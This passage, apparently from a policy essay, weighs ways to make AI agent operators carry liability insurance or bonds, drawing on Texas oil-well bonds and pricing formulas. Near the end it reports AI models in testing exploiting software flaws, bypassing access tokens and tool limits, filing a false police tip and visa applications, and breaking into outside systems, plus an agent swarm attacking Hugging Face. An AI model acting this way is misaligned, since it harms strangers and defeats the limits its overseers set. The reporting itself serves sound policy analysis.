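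A rule could let a rich developer prove that it can pay without buying insurance, as California does for driverless fleets. Cash is weak proof, though, because the developer can spend it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. A separate fund that only victims could draw on would be safer, but it would not provide the outside inspection that Weil and Trout want from insurers. The rule might therefore require some insurance as well.

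Even $131 billion is small next to the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than 120 times as much. A developer facing a loss of that size is as judgment-proof as the one in the running example.

### Paying for how customers use the model

The main weakness of insuring the model or developer is that the developer pays for risks it doesn't control. One customer may use agents only to summarise documents while another lets them pay invoices without supervision, so a single price for the model is too high for the first use and too low for the second.

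Suppose 500 careless customers in the running example cause 90 of the 100 ordinary claims each year, and 500 careful ones cause the other ten. Ordinary errors then cost an average of $3,600 per careless customer and $400 per careful one. If the developer passes on its premium by adding the same amount to every customer's bill, each pays $2,000 for these errors. A careless customer could halve its claims by spending $1,000 a year on supervision. That would prevent $1,800 of expected harm, but even if the developer's premium fell by the full $1,800, the customer's share of the saving would be $1.80.

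The usual reply is that the developer can pass the cost on by contract. It could charge careless customers $3,600 and careful ones $400, offer a discount to customers that require a person to approve large payments, or make customers reimburse it for claims that their carelessness causes. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see much of what each customer's agents do, perhaps more than an outside insurer could.

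The developer would, however, have to sort its 1,000 customers by risk, as an insurer does. It might see that an agent sent a payment but not learn that the payment was a mistake. It might also hesitate to charge a large customer more if a competitor charged everyone the same. A mandate for all developers would help with this pricing problem, because each competitor's insurer would also want to know about risky customers.

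A developer with enough bargaining power could also use reimbursement clauses to pass on the cost of its own faults. The Future of Life Institute says that developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses, and its liability bill would void any clause that made other companies reimburse a frontier developer for what the developer owed under the act. The developer could still charge more for risky uses, since a higher fee is not a reimbursement. An insurance rule could instead let a developer recover costs from a customer that had ignored a payment limit, but not from one that had merely installed a faulty update.

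Reimbursement also depends on the customer having money, and a small business may be unable to repay a $50,000 loss. Contracts do not help with people who download a model's weights for free, because the developer collects no fee from them and may not know who they are.

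## One bond or policy per deployed agent

A law could instead require the customer that runs an agent instance to provide a separate bond or policy for it, much as motor law requires insurance for each registered car. A customer with 20 instances would need ten times as much cover as a customer with two, and a victim could claim on the bond or policy of the agent that caused the harm. The rule would work only if people can count agents and tell them apart.

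### Counting a swarm

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine someone in 2030 who lets a Claude agent speed up a slow home network. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on an OpenAI model, while small open-source Qwen agents examine the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

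With a $10,000 bond per agent, the Claude agent and its copies would need $180,000 in bonds if they count as eighteen agents, but $10,000 if they count as one.

The same problem arises with real agents. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. At $10,000 per agent, the bonds would total more than $12 million if every agent on the board needed one, about $7 million if only the attackers did, or $10,000 if the swarm counted as a single agent. A rule that covered only deployed agents might require no bonds, because OpenAI was still testing the models.

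Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* ties each action to a human who may be responsible for it. *Thick identity* separates AI systems into agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent that misbehaved. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to treat them as one. Copies of a model could resemble the twins in either case.

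A victim mostly needs thin identity, to find out whose policy should pay. A rule that sets cover by the number of agents must also decide where one agent ends and the next begins. The agent's goals would be a poor basis for that decision because an insurer cannot reliably inspect them.

### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp. Humans would own the company and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would have to disclose its owners. An AI manager would hold the company's private cryptographic key and issue limited tokens to other agents. One copy's token might let it view network settings but not change them, and another's might let it spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the token against a public registry before accepting an instruction.

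Each action would leave a signed record linking it to the company and its owners, even after the agent disappeared. The FBI could trace the home network's connection without deciding how many Claudes there were.

The A-corp approaches thick identity indirectly. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager that controls an A-corp's assets has a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. In theory, A-corps that make bad choices will run out of assets, and each one that survives will come to behave like a single agent that tries to avoid paying damages. No A-corps exist yet to test this prediction, but an insurer could use the signed records even if it is wrong.

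An A-corp would be easier to insure than an instance because it lasts. An insurer could build a claims history for a company that had signed its agents' actions for three years, which it cannot do for a copy that exists for an hour.

However, an A-corp may have very little money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owners would normally lose only what they had invested, and the article proposes no minimum capital, bond or insurance. A customer could run its agents through an A-corp with $1,000 in assets. Courts sometimes make owners pay the debts of an underfunded company, but a victim would have to persuade a court to do this after the loss. An A-corp would therefore need its own financial responsibility rule.

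A bond would fit the theory better than ordinary insurance because the guarantor would reclaim any payment from the A-corp. The A-corp's manager would then still have a reason to prevent harm.

The customer would also decide how many A-corps to create, and could put all 20 instances in one or create 20. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each company costs money, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a good answer to needless splitting, but a customer might still want a separate A-corp for its riskiest agent, to protect its other assets from a large claim. A fixed bond for each A-corp would encourage the customer to put all its other agents in one.

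The article also answers broader objections. One is that it treats software as a person with fears and desires. The article replies that the agents only need to behave as if they pursued goals. Another is that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do serious harm. The article replies that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that courts could confiscate the ones an A-corp held. If A-corps came to control much of the economy, the article adds, governments could tax them and humans could vote to restrict them.

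Yuval Noah Harari objected in similar terms to a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026, which would create companies run entirely by AI agents. He warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that registration, disclosure of owners and revocable credentials would keep such companies under control. They criticise the Argentine bill for omitting these measures. The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents cause, but a victim may be unable to identify the company.

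An insurance rule can avoid most of this dispute by adopting the registry, the signed actions and the named owner without creating companies run by AI. The customer would then remain liable to the full extent of its assets.

### Identifiers and registration

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as who deployed it, how it had performed in tests and what incidents it had been involved in. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up its maintenance history. Proof of insurance could be part of the same record.

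An instance, defined as roughly one user's chat session, works as a unit for tracing harm but would be a strange basis for a bond. Asking the chatbot to regenerate a response creates another instance, so a per-instance rule would require a second $10,000 bond.

Short-lived agents cause a similar problem. A customer that always has 20 instances running but replaces each one every hour uses 175,200 instances a year. At $10,000 each, bonds for all of them would total $1.75 billion, while bonds for the 20 running at any one time would total $200,000. If a rule counts instances at all, it should count the largest number running at once.

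The identifiers could also link each copy to the instance that created it. The first Claude agent's bond could then cover its seventeen copies, and nobody would have to file anything when a new one started. But the same $10,000 would have to cover all the copies even if there were seventeen thousand of them.

Chan and colleagues note that someone could attach a genuine identifier to a different agent, as a thief can copy a number plate. Digital signatures would make this harder. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without identifiers use online services, perhaps with limits on how often they make financial transactions. A compulsory bond would need a stricter rule for payments, because customers could otherwise avoid the bond by leaving the identifier off.

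Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would register companies instead of individual agents. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and certify that they meet duties on privacy, security and loyalty to the user. Covered online platforms would then have to give those providers' agents access. The bill focuses on agents that consumers use for shopping and managing online accounts, so it would not reach many of the business agents in the running example. Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

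The law firm's summary mentions no bond or insurance requirement. According to the summary, the bill also does not say who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. A legislature could make proof of cover a condition of registration, since the FTC could already remove providers that broke the rules. That would put the duty on the provider, and the number of agents would matter only if the required amount rose with it.

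### Idle bonds

Suppose the law solves the counting problem and requires a $10,000 bond for each of the 20,000 instances in the running example. The bonds total $200 million, twice the $100 million in losses from the faulty update. But the update affects only 2,000 instances, and their bonds pay $20 million. Each victim receives $10,000 of the $50,000 they lost. The other 18,000 bonds, worth $180 million, pay nothing because those agents harmed nobody.

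The table compares this with other ways to arrange the bonds. It leaves out anything victims recover directly from the customers or the developer.

| Requirement | Total bonds | Paid after the faulty update | Each victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per instance | $200 million | $20 million | $10,000 |
| $50,000 per instance | $1 billion | $100 million | $50,000 |
| $200,000 per customer, usable for any of its instances | $200 million | $100 million | $50,000 |
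| $10,000 per instance, after each customer merges its 20 into one | $10 million | $10 million | $5,000 |

Separate bonds must total ten times the loss to pay every victim in full. If each customer can use its bonds for any of its instances, the original $200 million is enough, because no customer causes more than $100,000 of losses.

A bond costs money even if it never pays out. A customer that deposits cash cannot use it for anything else, and one that buys a bond from a guarantor pays a yearly fee. At 2% of the bond's value, the fees in the first row would be $4 million a year, as much as the expected loss from all claims, including those from the faulty update. Yet the guarantors would pay victims at most $1.4 million a year on average ($1 million for ordinary errors and $400,000 for the update), and they could reclaim it from the customers.

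The bonds also put the wrong party's money at stake. After the faulty update, the guarantors would seek repayment from the customers, although only the developer could have tested the update before release. The customers might then recover little from the developer, which would have posted no bond.

### Merging and splitting

A customer can reduce its bonds without reducing its risk. If it replaces its 20 instances with one that takes the same 100,000 actions a year, its bonds fall from $200,000 to $10,000. Its ordinary errors still cost $2,000 a year on average, and the faulty update still causes two losses of $50,000. If every customer did this, the total the bonds pay after the update would halve to $10 million.

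Merging can make the agents more dangerous. Twenty instances can each have access to one system, but a single instance that does all their work needs access to all twenty. An attacker who takes control of it can then reach every system. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to give agents no more access than they need, and companies that split work among instances to follow that advice would pay more under a per-instance bond. A customer would also pay more for adding an instance that only checked the others' payments. At 2%, the extra fee would be only $200 a year, but it would rise with the size of the bond.

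Other rules would encourage customers to split their agents. If the law exempted agents that could send less than $1,000 a day, a customer could divide an agent with a $9,000 daily limit into ten agents with $900 limits. None of the ten would need a bond, although together they could still send $9,000 a day.

Basing the bond on permissions would mostly solve both problems, as long as the rule added up the permissions of all the customer's agents. Twenty instances that can each send $10,000 a day would then need the same bond as one that can send $200,000 a day.

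### Evidence from Texas oil wells

Oil and gas regulators have long had to decide whether to require cover for each well or a single *blanket bond* for all of an operator's wells. When a company goes bankrupt without plugging its wells, the wells can leak into groundwater, and the state has to pay to plug them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas began requiring every operator to have a bond.

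A 2001 Texas law required each company to get a bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Before the change, companies with a clean record could pay a small annual fee instead. The regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that renewed just before the rule began with those that renewed just after.

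The rule raised the share of companies leaving the industry by about five to seven percentage points, from about 10%. Small companies accounted for most of the increase, according to the study's *Online Appendix*.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies, share leaving in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of companies, share leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
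| Wells abandoned each month by companies leaving the industry | About 16 | About 3 |

The smaller companies that stayed cut production by about 5%. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and well blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, notes that violations fell among small companies but not large ones. One would expect this difference if small companies had previously been judgment-proof.

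The evidence on exits is stronger than the evidence on accidents. The accident evidence relies on comparing the years before and after the law, and something else might have reduced blowouts at about the same time. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%, which is still large.

The study compares compulsory bonds with the earlier, looser rules. It does not compare per-well bonds with blanket bonds, but the Texas rules allowed both, so they show how much the choice of unit can affect the amount of cover. An operator could post $2 per foot of well depth, which came to $6,600 for a well of average depth, or one of the blanket bonds listed in LegalFix's *Section 91.1042. Blanket Bond*.

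| Wells of average depth | Bond at $2 a foot | Blanket bond | Blanket cover per well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $19,800 | $25,000 | $8,333 |
| 10 | $66,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 99 | $653,400 | $50,000 | $505 |
| 100 | $660,000 | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| 1,000 | $6.6 million | $250,000 | $250 |

Anyone with more than three average wells would save money by choosing the blanket bond. Because the bond amount rises in steps, a company with 100 wells could also cut its total bonds from $250,000 to $100,000 by splitting into two companies with 50 wells each, unless the regulator counted them together. Boomhower found that 1,175 of the 10,489 operators in the Texas data were linked to another operator, but treating related companies as one barely changed the results.

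Conduct seems to have improved even though many operators had little cover per well. One likely reason is that guarantors charged risky companies more. Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, reports typical fees of 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but more than 10% to 15% for companies with weak finances or poor safety records. A $25,000 bond would cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. The companies that left had 42% more rule violations per well than those that stayed.

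Guarantors of AI agents could likewise judge the customer as a whole, without requiring a separate bond for each instance. Their job would be harder, though, because every well eventually needs plugging, at a cost engineers can estimate, while a faulty update is rare and would affect every customer at once.

### Bonds that fall behind

Fixed amounts also become outdated. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* reports that Texas set its bond amounts in the early 1990s and that plugging a well now costs $20,000 to $40,000. The smallest blanket bond was still $25,000 in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 91.1042 — BLANKET BOND*. An operator with ten wells could therefore abandon all of them and leave enough money to plug about one. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) puts the state's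 bill for plugging and cleaning up abandoned wells at $202 million.

The federal Bureau of Land Management's 2024 rule was its first increase in bond amounts in more than 60 years, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025). The bond for one lease, a piece of land that may contain several wells, was due to rise from $10,000 to $150,000, and the bond for all of an operator's leases in a state from $25,000 to $500,000. For an operator with 100 leases in a state, the statewide bond would still provide only $5,000 per lease.

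Small operators told the newspaper that the increases threatened their survival. They may be right, because fees and collateral can drive out a careful company with little cash as well as a reckless one. Regular small increases would at least give companies time to adjust. An AI rule could let a regulator revise the required amount every year as agents gained new permissions.

Owners can also pass their risks to somebody else. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Wells that earned little were especially likely to go to companies worth little, and new owners were less likely to plug them. A business could similarly move its riskiest agents to a contractor or an A-corp with almost no assets. To prevent this, a rule could keep the original customer responsible until the new operator proves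 it has enough cover for all the agents it would then be running.

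## One policy per customer

A law could instead require each customer to hold one policy covering every agent it runs. Insurers already sell most AI liability cover this way. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary business policies that were not designed for agents. This unintended cover is shrinking. According to research by the broker Willis that Rosanes cites, professional liability insurers stopped leaving AI unmentioned during 2025 and began either covering it explicitly or excluding it completely.

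### Policies on sale

Several insurers now sell policies that name AI explicitly.

| Policy | Who is insured | Limit | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell AI Liability | Small or medium-sized American business that uses agents | Not in the launch announcement | The business's own losses and other people's claims |
| HSB AI Liability | Small or medium-sized business that uses AI | Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 themselves | Injury, property damage, libel, invasion of privacy and similar claims |
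| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Company that supplies AI to other businesses | Up to $50 million | Includes financial loss from false outputs, and data leaks |
| Cowbell Prime One | Company with $250 million to $1 billion in revenue | Up to $10 million | Cyber incidents, including AI-related ones |

Cowbell's AI liability policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Besides claims by outsiders, it can pay for investigating an incident, correcting wrong output, money an agent sent that the business cannot recover, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. Underwriters consider three AI-specific factors: how well the business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern them. Neither Bacudo nor Insurance Journal reports a price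 or any exclusions.

HSB, which belongs to the reinsurer Munich Re, sells a policy that pays for legal defence, settlements and judgments over claims that a business's use of AI caused bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. A $100,000 limit would match each customer's loss from the faulty update in the running example. But the policy would probably pay nothing for a payment to the wrong account, because that isn't one of the listed harms. If the agent had leaked someone's bank details instead, the victim might have a claim for invasion of privacy.

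AIUC's policies protect the business customers of AI companies and are backed by established insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC tests an agent against the company's own safety standard and prices the cover according to the results, Fortune (2025) reported at the company's launch. Its first policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. Munich Re has insured AI models against declining performance since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's of London in April 2025, according to Leung and colleagues. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) therefore overstates how new the policy was.

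Leung and colleagues also found that insurers specialise. Munich Re's public materials emphasise performance, Armilla's emphasise false outputs and general AI liability, and Coalition's emphasise fraud with faked audio and video. Insurers generally don't publish the full wording of these policies, so their exclusions are hard to compare. If a statute required "AI liability insurance" without listing the harms to be covered, a customer could comply by buying whichever of these policies was cheapest.

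A statute should also reserve the required limit for outsiders' claims. Suppose a policy has a single $1 million limit that also covers the business's own losses, and an AI agent stuck in a loop costs the business $950,000. If the insurer pays for that loss and an outsider then claims $200,000, only $50,000 of coverage is left. The business can decide for itself whether to insure its own losses.

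### What the customer controls

Bacudo describes three invented incidents that Cowbell used to illustrate its policy. An agent that handles invoices misreads their approval status and pays for cancelled orders without human sign-off. A quoting agent gets stuck in a loop, launches more and more agents and sends customers wrong prices, while weak spending controls let the charges mount. A bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using old rates, and nobody reviews them first.

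The developer could perhaps have made each of these mistakes rarer. But the customer decided what the agent could do without approval, and could have prevented most of the damage with a spending limit or a human check.

A policy per customer can reward those precautions. In the running example, a careless customer can prevent $1,800 of expected harm a year by spending $1,000 on supervision. If the developer holds the insurance and spreads the cost evenly, that customer's share falls by only $1.80. If the customer has its own policy and the insurer prices it correctly, the premium falls by $1,800, so the customer saves $800 after paying for supervision.

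But the insurer needs an inexpensive way to check the customer's supervision. A $2,000 inspection would cost more than the $1,800 it could save. Questionnaires cost much less, but customers can exaggerate their answers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with the large model developers to monitor policyholders' controls. This could cost far less per customer because the developers' servers already hold many of the settings.

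Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between the results is only suggestive. But an underwriter who assumes most clients are careful has little reason to offer careful clients a discount.

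Customers are also easier to identify than agents. A business has a registered name, a tax number and a bank account, and it usually still exists when someone files a claim. Its policy stays the same when the business merges 20 agent instances into one, or when a looping agent starts 500 copies of itself. A developer could refuse to open an account for a business that can't show proof of insurance, much as some American states refuse to register an uninsured car.

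A business could still move its riskiest agents into a subsidiary that has the minimum cover and no other assets, but a statute could make the parent company responsible for its subsidiaries' agents.

### Revenue and headcount

Insurers often use a company's revenue or payroll to estimate how much risk it brings. They also use revenue to decide who can buy some policies. Prime One, Cowbell's cyber policy for larger firms, is designed for companies within a revenue band (Cowbell, 2026). Revenue and payroll are easy to check, but an insurer can learn little from them about how a business uses AI.

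Suppose two customers each have $5 million in revenue. The first one's agents take 100,000 actions a year and the second one's take a million. At the example's average of 2 cents per action, ordinary errors cost $2,000 a year at the first and $20,000 at the second. An insurer that charged both the same share of revenue would need $11,000 from each to break even. The first customer would pay more than five times its expected claims and would probably leave if it could. The insurer would then collect $11,000 from the second customer and expect to pay out $20,000.

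A legal duty to buy insurance does not solve this, because the first customer can still switch to an insurer that asks better questions.

A premium based on headcount can fall just as a firm starts to rely much more on AI. If a firm replaces half of its 40 employees with agents, its premium falls by half.

AI use also changes faster than either measure. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If a customer's agent actions quadrupled while its revenue stayed flat, the cost of its ordinary errors would rise from $2,000 to $8,000 a year, and an insurer that looked only at revenue would not notice until the claims came in. Usage data would track this growth better. A thousand payments carry more risk than a thousand document summaries, however, and Cowbell's questions about authority and controls help account for that difference.

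### The faulty update with 1,000 policies

Suppose the law requires each of the 1,000 customers in the running example to hold $1 million of liability cover for harm by its agents, including financial loss. The faulty update causes $100,000 of losses per customer, a tenth of the limit, so all 2,000 victims recover in full. A single $25 million policy held by the developer would have paid about a quarter of their losses.

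The result depends on all customers being the same size. The faulty update affects one instance in ten, so $1 million is enough for a customer with up to 200 instances. A bank with 50,000 instances would have 5,000 losses totaling $250 million, and its $1 million policy would pay each victim $200. A large bank could pay the rest itself, but a young company with as many agents might not be able to. The required limit should therefore rise with what a customer's agents can do, as the required cover for an aircraft rises with its weight.

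The customers will be paid in full only if their insurers have enough money. A single insurer of all 1,000 customers would owe $100 million against $4 million in pure premiums. If ten insurers split the customers evenly, each would owe $10 million against $400,000 in premiums, still 25 times what it collected. An insurer would be safer if its customers used many different models, but three providers supply most of the market.

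Individual policies can hide this problem. An underwriter who looks at a single customer sees expected losses of $4,000 and losses of $100,000 in a bad year, which seems easy to insure. The danger is visible only when someone adds up all the customers that use the same model, and revenue and headcount don't show which model a customer uses.

### Policies that exclude the model's faults

Insurers can protect themselves by refusing to cover this kind of loss. Trout and colleagues advise them to do so for now, and to exclude "losses arising from failures of upstream AI model providers", which in the running example means the developer's failures. According to Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon explained the reasoning to the Financial Times. He said insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one client but could not readily price a provider's mistake that hit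 many clients at once. Kalinich also contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, so these are not two independent opinions, but the arithmetic above supports them.

With such an exclusion, the average pure premium per customer falls from $4,000 to $2,000. The policies still pay the $2 million of ordinary claims each year, but they pay nothing after the faulty update. The victims then have to pursue the customers, who may not have $100,000 to spare, or the developer, whose $20 million comes to $10,000 per victim. Every customer would have complied with the law by buying $1 million of cover, but none of the combined $1 billion would be available to the people harmed by the update.

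The exclusion could also remove cover for ordinary errors. Rosanes notes that when an agent causes harm, the business may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. An insurer with this exclusion has a reason to agree with the business. In Cowbell's invoice example, the agent misread an approval status, which could be seen as a failure of the model or as the business's failure to require sign-off. If seeing it as a model failure triggers the exclusion, the policy would cover very few agent errors.

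Cowbell's list of covered incidents includes "model drift" and "unstable behavior", both of which can originate with the developer. This suggests that its policy covers at least some upstream faults, although an exclusion elsewhere in the policy could remove that coverage.

A legislature could ban the exclusion, but premiums would rise and some insurers would probably stop selling the cover. It could allow a narrower exclusion that applied only when the same fault harmed people at, say, 50 or more customers, which would keep ordinary errors insured. Or it could allow the exclusion only if the developer had its own cover for the excluded losses. If the law doesn't address the exclusion, insurers will probably use the broad version.

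### Harm without a customer

Some people who run agents are not businesses. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read email, manage calendars and execute commands. It became popular with software developers in late January 2026, and by March more than 260,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, a site for sharing software. A hobbyist whose agent deletes a neighbour's files or attacks a stranger's server has no business insurance policy.

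A law could require individuals to buy a policy, but in the running example the pure premium for a single agent instance is $200 a year, and selling and administering such a small policy might cost nearly as much. Adding the cover to home insurance would be cheaper. Exempting individuals whose agents can spend only small amounts would be cheaper still, but it could leave some losses uninsured, because an agent with no access to money can still break into a server.

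People who download a model's weights are harder to reach. A business that does this still has a name and an address, so the law can require it to have insurance. But it doesn't need an account with the developer, so nobody checks for proof of insurance before its agents start running, and the regulator may not learn that the business uses AI until somebody complains. The regulator may never find out about an individual who runs the model at home, possibly in another country.

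Agents can also do harm before a developer has any customers for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites and servers while the company was testing them or using them internally. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, got around fees and access tokens to reach data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools, and submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

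On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police web form while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An insurer that based its price on a list of forbidden actions would have missed this risk, and a list of permitted actions would have been safer.

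Other tests led to 20 applications for American visas on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The government had not processed any of them when the problem came to light.

More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to attack a practice system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. OpenAI's models were also being tested when they attacked Hugging Face.

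A duty that applies only to customers would not cover losses caused by the developer's own instances. Suppose the developer in the running example tests the faulty update on 1,000 of its own instances with live internet access, and each causes a $50,000 loss to a stranger, for a total of $50 million. The customers' 1,000 policies pay nothing, because no customer has used the update yet, and the developer's $20 million is enough for only $20,000 per victim.

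Insurers would struggle to price this risk from what developers have published. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed and the share of test runs that had incidents. For the more serious incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases. That doesn't give an insurer a loss rate, because many of those runs may have had no internet access and so could not have harmed an outsider.

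The simplest remedy is to place the duty on whoever runs an agent, including a developer that runs its own model for testing or internal work. The law would also have to specify who insures a test that a partner builds and a developer runs. California already requires $5 million in insurance before a company tests a driverless car on public roads, and an AI law could require insurance before a developer gives an unreleased model live internet access. Insurers could attach conditions, such as monitoring. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches this behavior. An insurer could reasonably have asked for that monitoring before the tests began.

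## One charge or limit per action

A law could also count an agent's actions. If the action is the rating unit, the premium rises with each payment the agent makes or record it changes, much as a car's premium can rise with each mile driven. If the action is the limit unit, each action has its own maximum payout and retention. Charging by the action mostly affects what customers pay, while limiting cover by the action affects what victims receive and can leave them with nothing.

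### Charging for use

Trout and colleagues give a simplified formula for pricing AI insurance:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, exposure is the amount of use, and probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. The next two terms adjust for how the system is built and which industry uses it. The accumulation loading covers the risk that one fault harms many policyholders at once.

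In the running example, about one action in a million leads to an ordinary claim, which costs $20,000. A customer whose agents take 100,000 actions a year has expected ordinary losses of $2,000. An accumulation loading of 2, which accounts for the faulty update, raises this to $4,000. If the system and industry are average and the profit margin is 20%, the premium is $4,000 ÷ 0.8 = $5,000, or 5 cents an action.

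When there is little claims history, Trout and colleagues would estimate severity by attacking a system to see how badly it can fail, and probability by simulating its normal work to see how often it fails. Both methods test the current version of the system, while old claims reflect earlier versions. But measuring very rare failures takes a lot of simulation. If a system fails once in a million actions, an insurer would have to simulate 100 million actions to observe about 100 failures. That is as many actions as all 1,000 customers' agents take in a year.

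Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure exposure using data from the companies that supply the models, such as the number of requests a customer sends or the number of tokens (short pieces of text) its agents process. They compare this to the devices that record how commercial vehicles are driven. If premiums depended on usage, light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones, and insurance could become affordable for small deployments that a flat price would exclude.

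Requests and tokens are easy to count because developers already bill for them, but they are poor measures of risk. An agent that checks an invoice twice before paying it uses more tokens than one that pays immediately, so a customer whose premium was based on tokens would pay more for the more careful agent. Trout and colleagues also list more useful data that suppliers could provide, including how often agents take high-impact actions such as payments, which model version they use, and whether requests for human approval appear when they should.

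A flat charge per action still treats actions with different risks the same. Suppose a tenth of a customer's 100,000 actions are payments, and these cause nine-tenths of its $2,000 in ordinary losses. Each payment causes an average loss of 18 cents, and every other action about a fifth of a cent. If the customer replaced 5,000 record changes with 5,000 payments, its expected losses would rise by almost $900, but its total charge would stay the same.

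### Pricing a whole task

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that an insurer also needs to know who the agent is working for and what it is trying to do. Overwriting a database might cause no loss in a test environment but ruin a financial firm. The paper's insured unit is an *episode*, which combines one customer, one task and one *trace*. A trace is a record of the agent's messages and actions during the task. The agent must also have a *defined role*, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces.

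They calculate the expected claim from an episode as:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- p is the probability of a loss that could lead to a claim.
- v is a discount for how clearly the trace ties the loss to the agent, from 0 to 1.
- ρ is the share of each loss that the customer bears.
- S is the size of the loss, D is the retention, and C is the limit.
- E means the average over the possible sizes of the loss.

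The expected claim is the loss above the retention, capped at the limit, multiplied by the chance of a loss, the insurer's share and the strength of the evidence (v). Suppose an episode has a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, with a $10,000 retention and a $25,000 limit. The loss above the retention is $40,000, which the limit caps at $25,000. If the insurer's share is 90% and v is 0.9, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $25,000 = $405.

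To estimate p, the method scores each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It multiplies the first score by a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. It then combines the action scores into one score for the whole trace, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions.

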